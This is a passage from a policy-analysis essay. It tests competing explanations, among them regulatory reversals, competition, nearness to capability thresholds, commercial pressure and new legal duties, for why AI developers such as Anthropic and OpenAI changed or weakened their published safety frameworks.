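In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff leads developers to show some restraint whatever legislators do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but objects that Anthropic's position at the front also pushes its rivals to build powerful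 AI faster.

The same essay calls for federal legislation, with testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic published it less than four weeks after the Democrats won Congress, so the delay could be a response to a stronger regulatory threat, an attempt to show legislators that pauses are practical, or a reaction to the summer's incidents. Amodei says no particular incident triggered it.

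### What each explanation predicts

Developers may have changed their policies for several reasons that have nothing to do with the reversals. Each reason implies a different timing.

| Explanation | When promises should weaken |
|---|---|
| Weaker regulatory threat | Soon after each reversal, at most developers |
| Competition | When rivals catch up or release models with fewer safeguards |
| Unclear tests and costly thresholds | When a model comes close to a threshold |
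| Commercial pressure | Before important releases and share listings |
| New legal duties | Around January 2026, when SB 53 made published frameworks enforceable |

The weaker regulatory threat is most plausible as an explanation for the changes in spring 2025, when OpenAI revised its framework and some safety reports were not published on time. But competition could also explain them, because DeepSeek's R1, released on the day of the revocation, showed that a Chinese rival was close behind. The companies' wording fits competition better, since OpenAI's new clause concerns rivals and Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that a company that slows down alone will fall behind less careful ones.

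However, competition and the reversals are partly connected causes. The reversals removed or delayed rules that might have limited the competition, though they didn't create it.

The timing of individual policy changes matches models' approach to capability thresholds more closely than it matches the regulatory reversals. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it had to meet it. It removed the threshold for automated research two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out that a model had crossed it. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework just as Astra approached the Critical level. Companies easily make promises about distant models, then reconsider them when the models arrive. Kydland and Prescott found the same time inconsistency in governments, and it would have put pressure on the safety frameworks even if no rule had been vetoed or revoked.

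Commercial pressure is harder to test as an explanation because it is constant. It could explain the missing reports, since a company in a hurry would rather not spend time writing them. It is a poor explanation for Anthropic's November delay, which came within weeks of the company's stock market debut, when a newly public company has the most reason to show that it can ship products.

The date of version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy fits well with the idea that new legal duties prompted its changes. Once the law requires a company to follow what it publishes, its lawyers have reason to remove promises it may not keep. But Anthropic had already put its legal duties into a separate document, so it had less need to remove promises from its voluntary policy. The laws explain the increase in disclosure much better than the loss of the commitment to pause.

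This evidence doesn't show how much the reversals contributed because, as with the metal finishers, there is no unaffected group for comparison. The developers also copy one another. OpenAI modelled its reports on Anthropic's and drew on Meta's framework when it chose which dangers to track. If one company weakens a promise because of a reversal and others follow its example, an outsider will think several companies responded to the reversal when only one did.
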